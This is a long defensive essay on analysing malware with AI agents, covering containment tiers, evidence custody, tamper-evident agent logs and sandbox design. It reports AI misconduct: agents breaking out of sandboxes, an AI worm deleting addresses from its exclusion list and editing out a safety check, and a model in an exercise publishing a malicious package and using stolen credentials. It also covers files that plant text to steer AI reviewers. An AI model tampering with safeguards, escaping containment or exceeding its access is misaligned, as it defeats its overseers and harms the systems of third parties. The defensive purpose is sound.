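Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are the best-known attempt to adapt biosafety levels to AI, but they have never graded artifacts. When Anthropic introduced them in 2023, an ASL could refer to a model or to the safeguards around it. Since October 2024 it has referred only to the safeguards, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define tests for each next level in advance, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

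The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 keeps AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as names for the safeguards on existing models. For future models, Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer should make about the risk. WHO stopped using fixed packages of measures in 2020 for a similar reason.

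Competition also influenced Anthropic's safety commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company argues some of its old commitments make sense only if other developers match them. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause development when required safeguards are not ready, though GovAI adds that the company is not weakening any safeguard already in place. A company that sets its own malware tiers will face similar pressure whenever the top tier is slow or expensive, which is a reason to write the criteria down before a difficult case arrives.

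### Four illustrative tiers

The table below takes recognition into account, following DETER. It distinguishes reading an artifact from running it, based on WHO's emphasis on procedure, and limits tools and networks, following AISI. No standards body has endorsed the table.

| Tier | What the artifact can do | Read or run | What the agent can do and reach | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cause harm only if it runs | Read | Opens and decompiles files; cannot run them | No network and no credentials |
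| 2 | Known behaviour; does not spread | Run | Controls one virtual machine | Disposable virtual machine with a simulated network |
| 3 | Unknown or evasive, or contains text addressed to AI readers | Run | Controls a dedicated test machine | Dedicated hardware, outgoing traffic blocked by default, results checked before release |
| 4 | Spreads by itself or acts autonomously | Read or run | Could attack its own sandbox, whatever the artifact | Physically separate machines; a person approves every release |

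The highest tier from any column applies, so an agent that could attack its sandbox belongs in Tier 4 even if the artifact is trivial.

The more useful test under that rule is whether this agent, with these tools, can get out of this sandbox, rather than whether its model has ever escaped from any sandbox. In March 2026 AISI reported that advanced models could reliably break out of sandboxes with common configuration mistakes when researchers asked them to, so the broader test would require Tier 4 even for a strong agent opening a phishing email. An agent that can only read files has few means of attack. For an agent that runs code, the operator can put it in an empty copy of the sandbox and ask it to escape. A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the next attempt may succeed.

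A less capable agent is less likely to break out, so it may qualify for a lower tier. Anthropic reasons similarly about its products, judging the damage a model could do by both its capability and its control over its environment. On those grounds it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Choosing an agent to examine malware is harder, because weaker agents are also easier to fool, for instance with misleading function names, and so are more likely to call a malicious file safe. Where a wrong verdict would do serious harm, it may be better to use the stronger agent in the higher tier.

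Three artifacts show how the table works.

The known malicious document is a fake invoice with a hidden script. Its hash matches a sample that several security vendors have described. If the company only wants the web addresses in the script, the agent can read them in Tier 1. If the company wants to see what the script does when it runs, the agent opens the document in a Tier 2 virtual machine. DETER would have put the document in class 1, so the two schemes agree.

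The example package starts in Tier 1, as long as the agent unpacks the files without installing them. The agent can read most of the library that way. If it cannot decode the encrypted block by reading, it has to run the code, and an unknown package runs in Tier 3. DETER would have required a clean room from the start.

The two schemes differ most on a captured worm. If the worm is ten years old and every scanner recognises it, DETER would have assigned it to class 1 and let a researcher run it from home after a committee reviewed the experiment. The illustrative table puts it in Tier 4, because one escaped copy could keep infecting unprotected machines long after the laboratory noticed the mistake.

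Even for a worm, some analysis can be done outside Tier 4. Staff in Tier 4 can produce a text listing of the worm's instructions and pass only the listing to an agent in Tier 1. The listing cannot run, much as WHO's inactivated sputum sample cannot infect anyone, but it may still contain text meant to steer the agent.

### What a single number hides

Two Tier 3 artifacts can need quite different protection. One might be a package with comments telling AI reviewers to approve it. Dedicated hardware does little against this, because the package mainly threatens the agent's judgement. Another might be a program with no readable text that does nothing if it detects a virtual machine. This program needs dedicated hardware, because inside a virtual machine the agent would record a harmless run. An operator who knows only that both are Tier 3 may spend money on the wrong protection. AISI's separate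 axes would show that the program needs a stronger host setting, but none of the three covers the risk that text will mislead the agent.

The table doesn't fit hazardous data well. If an agent has to check a BDL-4 dataset for errors, the job looks like Tier 1 because the agent doesn't run anything, but a careless summary could reveal the information the restrictions protect. The operator could keep Tier 1's read-only tools and add Tier 4's rule that a person approves every release. METR's levels with named exceptions are a good model for recording this. The label "Tier 1, with human-approved release" is much more informative than either tier number alone.

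A setting such as "no network" limits where information can go, but not what the agent can read. AISI cut an agent called OpenClaw off from all outside systems except internal proxies that connected it to language models, and asked it to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name, worked out part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of research activity. If the example package steered an agent in such an environment, the agent's report could include those details. An agent that uses a hosted model also sends whatever it reads to the model's provider, and for a restricted dataset that may already count as a release.

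A tier number also doesn't specify when the agent needs human approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can work without supervision or ask the user before every tool call. The same agent can therefore operate at different levels of trust, depending on the task and how much risk the operator accepts. In Tier 3, an operator might let the agent run the package freely but require approval before it fetches anything from the attacker's server.

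However, separate settings on three axes with three levels each would give 27 combinations, and few people would remember what all of them required. The tier is still useful as a quick signal to everyone involved, as "BSL-3" is in a laboratory. The record beside it can list the settings and exceptions, with the reasons for them.

### Raising the tier during an examination

A risk assessment made at the start can go out of date quickly, because an agent can change the situation several times in an hour. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticised OpenAI on this point after the Hugging Face intrusion. In Alabi's view, the company relied on a judgement of the model's intent from the start of the test, although a long task can create new risks. Each new capability should prompt a reassessment of what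 the model can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue.

The example package could pass through three tiers in one afternoon. The agent reads the files in Tier 1 but cannot decipher the encrypted block. The operator moves the work to Tier 3 and lets the package run. The block then decrypts into code that searches for other machines to infect, so the package is a worm and belongs in Tier 4. If the operator switches to a stronger model, adds a tool or gives the agent a password, the earlier assessment no longer covers the agent either.

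Software can make some of these adjustments automatically. *AgentKernel* (2026) says that most sandboxes have a single boundary between inside and outside. It proposes a system that recalculates permissions at every tool call, based on the agent's identity, the origin of its inputs and how far untrusted material has contaminated its memory. An agent that had just read the package's comments could then lose access to a tool it had a minute earlier. This helps with small changes within a tier, but software cannot turn a virtual machine into a physically separate computer.

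If an artifact turns out to need a higher tier, the operator has to stop the work and move it there. The safest way is to put a fresh copy of the original artifact in a clean environment at the higher tier and treat the old environment as contaminated. The agent's notes may also be contaminated, since the artifact could have influenced what the agent wrote. A new agent can use them as leads if it rechecks each finding.

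The agent should be able to ask for a higher tier at any time, but only a person should decide to lower it. Raising the tier unnecessarily wastes time, while lowering it without justification could let the artifact escape containment. An attacker also has an incentive to write text that persuades an agent that a file is harmless.

Attackers could also exploit the increases. A line addressed to AI readers is easy to add, and someone could put one in thousands of harmless packages to fill a company's Tier 3 machines. But if the company is only deciding whether to use an unfamiliar library, it can reject the library as soon as the agent finds such a line and reserve those machines for packages it has already installed.

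An emergency may justify loosening one control while keeping the others. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift BDL restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak, because public health agencies need to share it quickly. During a fast-moving malware attack, an operator could speed up approval to share the network addresses that other defenders need to block, while keeping the malware itself on separate machines.

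## Receiving and preserving the artifact as evidence

An operator can restart an examination at a higher tier only if an untouched copy of the artifact still exists. Forensic units have routines for keeping one. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012) is the international standard, and the steps in its title mean finding the evidence, gathering any physical items that hold it, copying the data and keeping the copy intact. For organisations that investigate their own incidents, NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, published in 2006 by the US standards institute, gives more practical detail. British police work from four principles, which Williams (2012), in *ACPO Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence*, sets out for the Association of Chief Police Officers:

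1. Nobody should change data that a court may later rely on.
2. Anyone who has to open original data must be competent to do so, and able to explain in evidence what they did and what it implies.
3. A record of every process applied to the evidence should exist, and an independent third party should be able to follow it and reach the same result.
4. The person in charge of the investigation is responsible for compliance with the law and these principles.

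An AI agent can't testify, so the second principle is reason enough to keep it away from the original artifact. Under the fourth principle, a named person is responsible for the examination, however much of it the agent does.

An organisation often doesn't know at the start whether a case will end in a prosecution or a dismissal, and NIST advises preserving the evidence when in doubt. However, few malware samples reach a court, and no company could photograph and bag thousands of them a day. Williams allows a proportionate approach if investigators record their reasons. For most packages, a script that stores a read-only copy with a hash and a log entry is probably enough.

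### Taking in the example package

The first step is to identify what might be evidence. The company's build system has already installed the library, so the installation script has run there. Possible evidence includes the package file, the files it installed, the build log, the firewall log, the build server's memory, and the registry page that shows who uploaded the package and when. NIST ranks sources by likely value, how quickly they could disappear, and how much effort they take to collect. The server's memory disappears when somebody switches the machine off, and the registry page may disappear as soon as PyPI removes the package, so the company should save both early.

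Collection, in the ISO/IEC sense, means taking physical items. Here that might be the build server's disk, or nothing if the server is a rented virtual machine.

Staff should next save the package file directly from the registry, because Python's standard installer can run part of a package's build script even when told only to download the package. They should also save the copy left on the build server, since a difference between the two would be a finding. NIST distinguishes a logical backup of a disk, which copies the visible files, from a bit stream image, which copies everything, including the remains of deleted files. If the installation script erased itself from the server's disk after running, only a bit stream image could still contain it.

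Under NIST's procedure, the examiner hashes the original, copies it, hashes the copy, and then hashes the original again. If the first two hashes match, the copy is exact, and if the third also matches, copying did not alter the original. The examiner then keeps a master copy and makes a working copy from it. If an agent damages the working copy, the examiner can make another from the master.

Sealing a physical exhibit means putting it in a numbered bag that shows if someone has opened it. To seal the package, the company stores the master where the agent's account can't write to it and keeps the hashes somewhere else, on write-once media or on paper. Analysts often lock malware in a password-protected archive so that nobody runs it by accident and antivirus software doesn't delete it. The archive has a different hash from the file inside, so the log should include both.

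The chain-of-custody log begins when the first person touches the evidence, and NIST suggests having one evidence custodian label and record everything. An entry for the package would include the time, the download address, the program that fetched it, the file's size and hash, and the location of the master copy. If an automated account fetched the package, the entry should also include the name of the person responsible for that account.

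The agent receives its working copy only after that. If it decrypts the hidden block, the result is a new file with its own hash and a log entry linking it to the package. The same goes for anything the agent downloads, with permission, from the attacker's server. Williams warns police that visiting a website leaves "footprints" that can alert its owner. An attacker who notices the visit may withdraw the file, so the first download may be the only one the company gets.

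### Testing the barrier against changes

Examiners who copy a disk usually connect it through a write blocker. *A Strategy for Testing Hardware Write Block Devices* (2006), from NIST's tool-testing project, describes a write blocker as a filter between the computer and the disk that should give access to all the data and prevent any change to it. NIST tests both functions. According to a summary from the US Office of Justice Programs, one commercial model blocked every command that would have changed stored data and returned the data it read unaltered.

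Many laboratories test their own write blockers by trying to write to a protected drive, trying to format it, and checking whether anything changed. Livelsberger (2012), in *An Alternate Methodology for Validating Hardware Write Block Devices*, explains that this test is incomplete because an operating system normally uses only a few of the available write commands. The two main families of disk commands had 17 and 20 of them. NIST's programs sent 19 write commands, each to a different place on the disk, so that the location of any change would identify the command responsible. Of three blockers from leading manufacturers, one let a write command through over its USB connection. The operating systems Livelsberger tested used a different command, so ordinary copying would probably have done no damage. The fault was in a 2008 version of the device's firmware, and the manufacturer fixed it.

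The example package comes over the internet, so file permissions have to prevent changes in place of a write blocker. Like a write blocker, they need thorough testing, because an agent can change a file through a command line, a text editor, a decompiler that saves its work, or a script it writes. Trying only one of these and seeing an error message is an incomplete test. A better test is to put a dummy file in the master's place, try every tool the agent has, and compare the file's hashes from before and after.

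### What a matching hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. If one bit of the package changes, roughly half the bits of the hash change, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 value. NIST's guide names two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, and recommends SHA-1, but that advice is out of date because researchers have produced pairs of different files that share an MD5 hash and, since 2017, pairs that share a SHA-1 hash. Someone who prepared such a pair could have an examiner clear the harmless file and then distribute the harmful one.

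Matching hashes don't show who made a copy or whether that person copied the right file. If someone swapped the package before the first hash, every later check will succeed. Checks will also succeed if an intruder replaces both the file and the recorded hash, so NIST keeps hashes in a separate, secured place. A digital signature can tie a hash to whoever holds the signing key, but the signer may have misidentified the file.

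PyPI publishes a hash for each file it hosts. If the hash of the company's copy matches, the company knows it is examining the file PyPI distributed. The company still doesn't know who wrote the library, or whether the account that uploaded it belonged to its apparent owner. The compromised LiteLLM versions of March 2026 would have passed this check, because PyPI was distributing them.

### What the agent's log must contain

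To repeat an agent's work, a second examiner needs evidence from the software around the model as well as the agent's final report. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this software the harness. It runs the model's tool calls, returns the results, shortens old conversation to save space, and manages the agent's memory. If the harness cuts a long decompiler listing before the model reads it, the log should contain both the full listing, which is the evidence, and the shortened version, which the model used to reach its conclusion.

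| Record | Why a second examiner needs it |
|---|---|
| Hash of every file the agent received or created | To start from the same material and trace each new file back to the package |
| Model version requested, version the provider reported, and settings | To know which model did the work, since a provider can change what a name refers to |
| Every prompt, including standing instructions and summaries of earlier steps | To see what the operator told the model, and whether text from the artifact got mixed in |
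| Every tool call, with exact inputs, tool version and unedited output | To run the same tool on the same data |
| A table linking each reference in the report to a stored record | To check a finding against its evidence |
| Human approvals, with names and times | To establish who allowed a risky step |
| Network and system logs that the agent can't write to | To find actions missing from the agent's own log |

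Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* that a missing linking table is easy to overlook. They took 64 cases from the saved logs of agents that worked in a simulated bank and cited their sources with short labels such as "in-3". Two language models read the logs and had to work out which record each citation meant. In 28 cases, the logs alone were not enough to establish this without the table that matched labels to records. Without the table, Anthropic's Sonnet still gave unsupported answers in 26 of those 28 cases, and 22 of those answers happened to be correct. With the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported.

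Those 22 guesses would have counted as successes in an accuracy score, but they would be a problem in an investigation because nobody could show from the file why they were right. If the agent reports that the example package contacts a certain server and cites "output 12", the log has to record which output that was. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (Khatiwala, Addai and Xu, 2026) similarly uses fixed identifiers to trace evidence found by a model back to the raw data.

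The log itself also needs protection against editing. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, uses a hash chain. Each entry has a number and contains the hash of the entry before it:

*hash of entry n = SHA-256 (hash of entry n − 1, the number n, contents of entry n)*

If someone edits entry 40, its contents no longer match its hash. If they correct that hash, it no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, and so on to the end. A person who controls the entire log could recalculate every later hash and leave no break. To catch this, the operator regularly copies the latest hash to a place that person can't change. Such logs have no settled format yet, although *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) cites a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The same paper notes that the EU's AI Act makes automatic logging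 compulsory for high-risk systems but does not require cryptographic protection against tampering.

An unbroken chain can still lack events that nobody recorded. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) therefore separates a log's integrity from its completeness, and wants every claim about an agent to specify which records would settle it and who writes them. In an invented example, a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window for one email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no confirmation for it. That email disproves the claim if the server's records are complete, but if they are missing, the claim can't be settled.

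To prove that its agent never contacted the attacker's server, the company needs a log of the whole examination from a firewall that all the agent's traffic had to pass through. The agent's own log isn't enough, however well protected it is.

Even with good logs, a reviewer may not be able to tell why an agent went wrong. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a benchmark of failures in teams of agents, on which the best of three initial methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. A reviewer may find it easier to check the agent's conclusion than to reconstruct how the agent reached it.

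### Repeating the work when the model's output varies

ISO/IEC uses "repeatability" for getting the same results in the same test environment, and "reproducibility" for getting them in a different one, such as one with another computer and operator. A decompiler's results are normally both repeatable and reproducible, but a language model may give different results even in the same environment.

A model picks each word from a range of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Yun and colleagues set it to zero and, where the provider allowed, fixed the seed that starts the random number generator. They caution that a model hosted by a provider may still produce different output from one run to the next. In an agent, one changed word early on may lead to a different tool call, which returns different data and sends the rest of the run down a different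 path. The provider may also retire the model before a case comes to trial. A company can avoid this by running an open model on its own machines and saving the exact files, though that model may be weaker.

Even if an agent gave the same verdict on the example package ten times, it could be making the same mistake each time. *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes a way to record and replay agent runs, cites tests of financial agents over thousands of runs that found no detectable relationship between how consistent an agent's decisions were and how accurate they were.

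The second examiner can avoid much of the difficulty by repeating the agent's tests without trying to reproduce its reasoning. Human analysts don't think through a sample in the same order twice either, and courts don't ask them to. Suppose the agent reports that part of the encrypted block contains a web address when decrypted with a certain key. Even if the agent found the key by a lucky guess on its fortieth attempt, anyone with the master copy can apply the key to the same bytes, without using the language model, and see whether the address appears.

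Some findings are harder to repeat. A package's behaviour may depend on the date or on a remote server's response, so the examiner has to record the network traffic during the run. No single test can confirm that a package contains nothing harmful. That conclusion depends on how thoroughly the agent searched, and the log can show at most which parts it opened and which it skipped. A "malicious" verdict with a working decryption key is therefore much stronger evidence than a "safe" verdict, even from the same agent. When a "safe" verdict matters, a second examination by a different model or a person is more useful than a rerun.

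### Guidance on AI in forensics

The established rules predate agents but still apply to intake. A national standards board reviewed the ACPO (2012) guide in March 2021 and judged it dated but still current. In *ACPO principles for digital evidence*, however, Horsman questions whether the four principles remain wholly valid. ISO/IEC's standard explicitly does not cover analysis, where an agent does most of its work.

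Newer guidance has not filled that gap. In England and Wales, the second version of the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), a statutory code, came into force in October 2025. Four months later the regulator's advisers, the Digital Forensics Specialist Group (2026), discussed AI tools for reviewing evidence and concluded that police need a clear process for assessing them before adopting them. One member worried that suppliers were offering police a lot of new technology without enough testing. Any revised code would come in 2027 at the earliest.

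In the United States, the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) publishes much of the profession's detailed advice. As of late July 2026, only one of its more than 100 final documents had "artificial intelligence" in the title, a 2021 overview of trends in video analysis. Federal judges have been considering a rule on AI-generated evidence that lawyers introduce without a human expert witness. According to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026), the lawyers who testified at a January hearing were sceptical. A company that has a human analyst check the agent's findings and vouch for them would have less need for such a rule.

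The forensic profession still has to work out what makes an AI system's record useful as evidence, according to Scanlon's (2026) journal editorial, *Investigation of large language models, GenAI, and proprietary AI systems*. The table above is therefore an extrapolation from older rules and recent research, and no court has endorsed it.

### Where good custody records were not enough

Four well-known failures show how much can go wrong while the evidence itself stays properly labelled and stored.

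German police spent years looking for a woman they called the Phantom of Heilbronn. Her DNA had turned up at about 40 crime scenes in Germany, Austria and France, including the 2007 murder of a police officer in Heilbronn. Then a test on a male asylum seeker's papers found the woman's DNA, and a repeat test did not. In March 2009 investigators concluded that she had committed none of the crimes. The DNA belonged to a worker who had handled the cotton swabs during manufacture. The swabs had been sterilised, but sterilising kills microbes without necessarily removing DNA. Custody records couldn't catch the contamination because it happened in a factory, and the records started at the crime scene.

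A sandbox can carry contamination from one case into the next. If an operator reuses a virtual machine, or an agent keeps its memory between cases, a web address from last week's malware could appear in the report on the example package. Laboratories run blank samples to detect this kind of contamination. The operator can do the same by running the agent in the same environment on a package known to be harmless and checking for findings that shouldn't be there.

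In Casey Anthony's 2011 murder trial in Florida, prosecutors told the jury that someone had used the family's computer to visit a web page about chloroform 84 times. The page had been visited once. A program had misread the browser's history file and attached another website's count to the chloroform page. The program's developer discovered the error after testifying and alerted the authorities. Hashing the disk would not have caught the error, since the data had not changed, and rerunning the program would have produced 84 again. A second program exposed the mistake because it had counted only one visit. For the example package, repeating an agent's tool call can confirm that the agent reported the output honestly, but an important finding also needs to be checked with a different tool or against the raw bytes.

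In 2024, the Colorado Bureau of Investigation announced that a DNA analyst with nearly three decades of service had deleted and altered data and left out results, in some cases avoiding further testing. Its review eventually identified more than 1,000 affected cases but did not find that she had invented DNA matches. Prosecutors charged her with 102 felonies in January 2025, and the state set aside about $7.5 million for retesting and for reviewing convictions. The chain of custody didn't reveal the problem because it recorded who had the samples, not whether the reported results were complete. Colleagues had raised concerns years earlier, but the laboratory's stored test data exposed the problem only in 2023, when an intern noticed that some values were missing.

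A hash-chained log would have revealed such deletions, but only once someone checked it. An agent that can edit its own log is in the same position as that analyst, whether it deletes an entry to hide a mistake or just to tidy up. The harness should therefore write the log, and the agent should have no access to it.

In the last case, the evidence could attack the examiner's equipment. Signal, which makes a messaging app, examined the software that Cellebrite sells to police for reading seized phones. In April 2021 Signal reported that a specially prepared file on a phone could take control of the computer running the software. The file could then change the report on that phone, and earlier and later reports on other phones, without disturbing the timestamps or checksums that would normally reveal an alteration. The barrier between the evidence and the program reading it had failed. Cellebrite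 updated its products, and some defence lawyers used the finding to challenge evidence. Signal demonstrated the flaw in its own test and did not report anyone exploiting it in a real case.

Custody records would not have revealed such an attack, because the phone would still have been in its evidence bag and its copy would have matched, even though the report was false. Hostile files are routine in malware analysis, though unusual on a seized phone, so finished reports, logs and master copies belong on a machine that never opens the artifact.

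## Isolating the examination

Once the master copy is stored safely, the artifact needs somewhere to run. Barriers are best judged by what the artifact still shares with the outside, because every shared component is a possible way out.

### From process limits to a separate network

The innermost barrier limits what a single running program can do. A program gets files, network connections and almost everything else through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can block some of these calls. But the program still shares the operating system with everything else on the machine, and one flaw in the kernel can undo the limits.

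A container gives a program its own view of the files and the network, but the program still uses the host computer's kernel. A userspace kernel, such as Google's gVisor, sits between the program and the host kernel and handles most system calls itself, so fewer reach the host.

A virtual machine has its own kernel but shares the host's processor, memory and hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine and imitates its disk, network card and other devices. A full virtual machine imitates many devices, and a flaw in any of them could let a program escape. A lightweight one imitates only a few, so there is less to attack, but it can't run some artifacts, such as those that need Windows.

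On dedicated hardware, the artifact runs on its own computer, with no hypervisor to attack or detect. This is useful for examining malware that stays inactive inside virtual machines. The computer still has a network connection, and an infection in its firmware can survive a disk wipe and affect the next examination. A physically separate network has no cable or wireless link to anything else, so its only connection to the outside is through people and the storage media they carry.

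| Barrier | What the artifact still shares with the outside | Suitable tier |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits | The operating system, apart from what the limits close off | An extra layer in any tier, never the only one |
| Container or userspace kernel | The host's kernel, directly or through an intermediary | Tier 1, around the tools that open the file |
| Lightweight virtual machine | Processor, memory and a small hypervisor | Tier 2, for Linux artifacts |
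| Full virtual machine | Processor, memory and a large hypervisor | Tier 2, for Windows and full desktops |
| Dedicated hardware | A filtered network connection | Tier 3 |
| Physically separate network | People and storage media | Tier 4 |

Tier 1 needs a barrier even though the agent cannot run the artifact. Decompilers and unpacking tools are complicated programs, and a malformed file can exploit a flaw in one of them, as happened with Cellebrite's phone-reading software.

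*AI Code Sandboxes* tested five products with their default settings to measure how much of the host each one exposes. It ran the same data-processing job in each and counted the different kinds of system call that reached the host. It also checked how many of 14 previously exploited kernel functions a program inside each sandbox could reach.

| Product | Type | Kinds of system call to the host | Risky functions reachable, of 14 |
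|---|---|---|---|
| daytona | Container | 62 | 11 |
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | 41 | 5 |
| microsandbox | Lightweight virtual machine | 25 | 11 |
| e2b | Lightweight virtual machine | 13 | 7 |
| arrakis | Lightweight virtual machine | 8 | 12 |

Only the first count separates the types neatly. Arrakis sends the fewest kinds of call to the host but leaves the largest number of risky functions within reach. The second count also means different things for different types. In a virtual machine, the machine's own kernel normally handles the request, so an attacker who defeats it still has to get through the hypervisor. In the container, the host's kernel handles the request, and a flaw there gives the attacker the host. *AI Code Sandboxes* declines to combine its measurements into a ranking, which seems right given results like these.

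Patching differed even more between products. When researchers report a flaw privately before publishing it, the makers of the underlying engines typically release a fix on the day of publication. Products that bundle those engines took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt the new version. As of May 2026, self-hosted e2b had kept the same default engine version for 399 days. Customers of e2b's cloud service can't tell which version they are using.

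The engine inside microsandbox has no published security flaws, but *AI Code Sandboxes* found no public automated testing or academic study of it, so it may have undiscovered flaws. An operator choosing a sandbox should therefore ask how quickly it receives fixes and who has tried to break it, as well as which type it is.

### Separating the agent from the artifact

Installing an agent on the same machine as the running program it studies is a bad idea, even though it is the simplest setup. The agent has to keep contacting its language model. If the model runs elsewhere, the test machine needs a network route to it and usually a secret key to pay for its use. The program could then use the route and steal the key. It could also alter the agent's tools, notes and log.

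A safer design puts the agent on one machine and the artifact on a separate test machine, with a small relay program between them. The agent sends commands to the relay, which runs them on the test machine and returns the results. The test machine needs no connection to the model.

The operator then has to decide what may cross the relay. The working copy of the artifact and the agent's commands go in, but passwords and the agent's memory of other cases never do. Text output, screenshots, recordings of network traffic, and the names and hashes of new files come out. Any new file goes into storage as evidence, and the agent examines it later as a separate artifact under Tier 1 conditions. The two machines share no folders and no clipboard, because these would let files across without a check.

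The relay can offer the agent a full command line or a short menu of commands, such as "start the sample", "take a screenshot" and "fetch the log". A menu limits the harm a misled agent can do, but it also prevents the agent from following up an unexpected clue. The agent rarely needs more than the menu for known artifacts, but it will often need the command line for unknown ones, which is one reason unknown artifacts belong in a higher tier.

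Text crosses the relay in either case, and some of it comes from the attacker. Separating the machines protects the agent's keys and files, but the attacker's text can still mislead the agent.

In 2026 a security company lost credentials because its malware scanner ran a malicious package where the package could reach them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the model Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for part of a simulation and published the package on PyPI. It was available for about an hour, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it. One was the company's scanner, which routinely installs Python packages to check them. The package's code sent the company's credentials to a collection point the model had set up, and the model used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure. Anthropic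 believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

Either of two ordinary measures would probably have prevented the theft. The company could have kept working credentials off the machine that installed the package, so the code had nothing to steal, or blocked the machine's outside connections, so the code could not send anything away. The company's scanner was doing a routine job, examining every new package as the example package's owners now want to examine theirs, and the attacker did not know that the company existed.

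### Enforcement beyond the agent's reach

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, researchers in Toronto and Cambridge, had to contain a more difficult artifact that was itself an agent. Their worm, described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), uses a language model to plan a new attack for each computer it finds. They released it into a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, in 15 runs of seven days each. On average, it took control of 23 machines and copied itself to 20.

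The worm tries to gain administrator rights on every machine it attacks, which let it switch off any safeguard on that machine. Guan and colleagues found that it tampered with safeguards without being prompted. They had given it a list of addresses to leave alone, and at various points it found the list and removed its target's address. When a safety check wrongly stopped new copies from starting on some machines, the worm edited out the check.

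Their rule is therefore that enforcement "must reside in a privilege domain the agent cannot reach". In their laboratory, this is the host's operating system, which runs beneath the virtual machines. They rejected containers because an agent with administrator rights could attack the shared kernel. They would have preferred a smaller hypervisor, like those cloud companies use, but they needed Windows machines, direct access to graphics processors for some machines, and folders the worm could read but not change.

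Four layers apply the rule:

1. A firewall on the host drops whatever leaves a virtual machine unless it is on a short list. The list covers traffic between machines in the same run, web requests, and a few services such as the clock.
2. A proxy intercepts the web requests and answers them from a store of software packages that the researchers filled before the experiment. To the worm this looks like internet access, though a request for anything outside the store returns an error.
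3. The laboratory's own servers cannot open connections to the internet. Without this layer, the proxy or the service that looks up web addresses might pass a request on to the real internet.
4. The worm needs a permit from a service on the host before it starts, and the service refuses any request from outside the test network. This stops a researcher from launching the worm on a laptop by accident. Guan and colleagues don't count it as a security boundary, because anyone with the source code could delete the check.

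The firewall deliberately lets web requests through, so containing them depends on the second and third layers. Those layers are most likely to fail through staff mistakes. Once a minute, a watchdog program restores the rule that sends web requests to the proxy, in case someone has deleted it. Another program tests all the containment rules, and if any fails, the permit service stops issuing permits.

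Stopping an agent also works better from outside its virtual machine. In one run, the researchers accidentally left administrator passwords among the worm's files, and it spread through almost the entire network. They shut down its copies by hand but missed one, which infected the network again. If they had switched off the virtual machines from the host, they would not have needed to find every copy.

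In biosafety terms, the virtual machine is the primary containment, and the firewall, the proxy and the isolated servers are the secondary containment. The permit resembles a rule against opening a vial in the corridor. A laboratory's walls and exhaust filters still work after the cabinet breaks, but the firewall in the worm study runs on the same computer as the virtual machines, so an agent that broke out and took over the host could turn it off. Running the firewall on a separate device would make the two barriers more independent and is the better choice for Tier 3 and above.

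No copy of the worm left the laboratory, which is good evidence that the isolation works against accidents and agents of similar ability. But the worm used a 2025 model small enough for a single graphics processor, and it attacked applications and operating systems, never the hypervisor, which Guan and colleagues name as a remaining weak point. After the experiments, they also found a gap in a firewall rule that could have let a virtual machine send one-way messages to a few services on the host, and they recommend a stricter rule.

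### The network problem

Malware with no network access may do nothing worth recording. The hidden block in the example package may only fetch more code, and the program may stop if the fetch fails. But malware with an open connection can attack strangers, send spam or infect other machines. Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues (2011) describe this conflict in *Practical Containment for Measuring Modern Malware Systems* and complain that researchers often treated containment superficially or ignored it.

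Simulated services are the safest compromise. The operator sets up a server that returns an address for any name the artifact looks up, and other servers that accept any web request or email. The operator can then see which addresses the artifact tries to reach and what it tries to send, and nothing reaches the real internet. But a simulated server can't supply a file it doesn't have, and some malware waits for an answer that only its own server would give. The absence of malicious behavior on a simulated network is therefore weak evidence that a program is harmless.

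The worm study's store of packages is a more realistic version. It worked because the researchers could predict which ordinary software the worm would try to download. Small mistakes can still reveal a simulation. On one target, the researchers forgot to install the certificate that made the proxy look genuine, and the worm detected the errors and found another way to download its packages. The proxy answered those requests too, so containment held, but malware designed to detect a laboratory could have recognized one from the same errors.

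Developers are also isolating their own models. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company made this change after a series of incidents and now uses offline environments.

A third possibility is to record the real servers' answers once and replay them. Graziano, Leita and Balzarotti point out in *Towards Network Containment in Malware Analysis Systems* that a sample's behaviour depends on outside servers the analyst does not control, which makes a run hard to repeat as well as to contain. Their system learns from recorded conversations how a server responds, then imitates it without needing to know the protocol in advance. A second examiner can run the sample against the same answers months later, when the real server may have disappeared. However, making the recording requires letting the sample contact the real server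 first.

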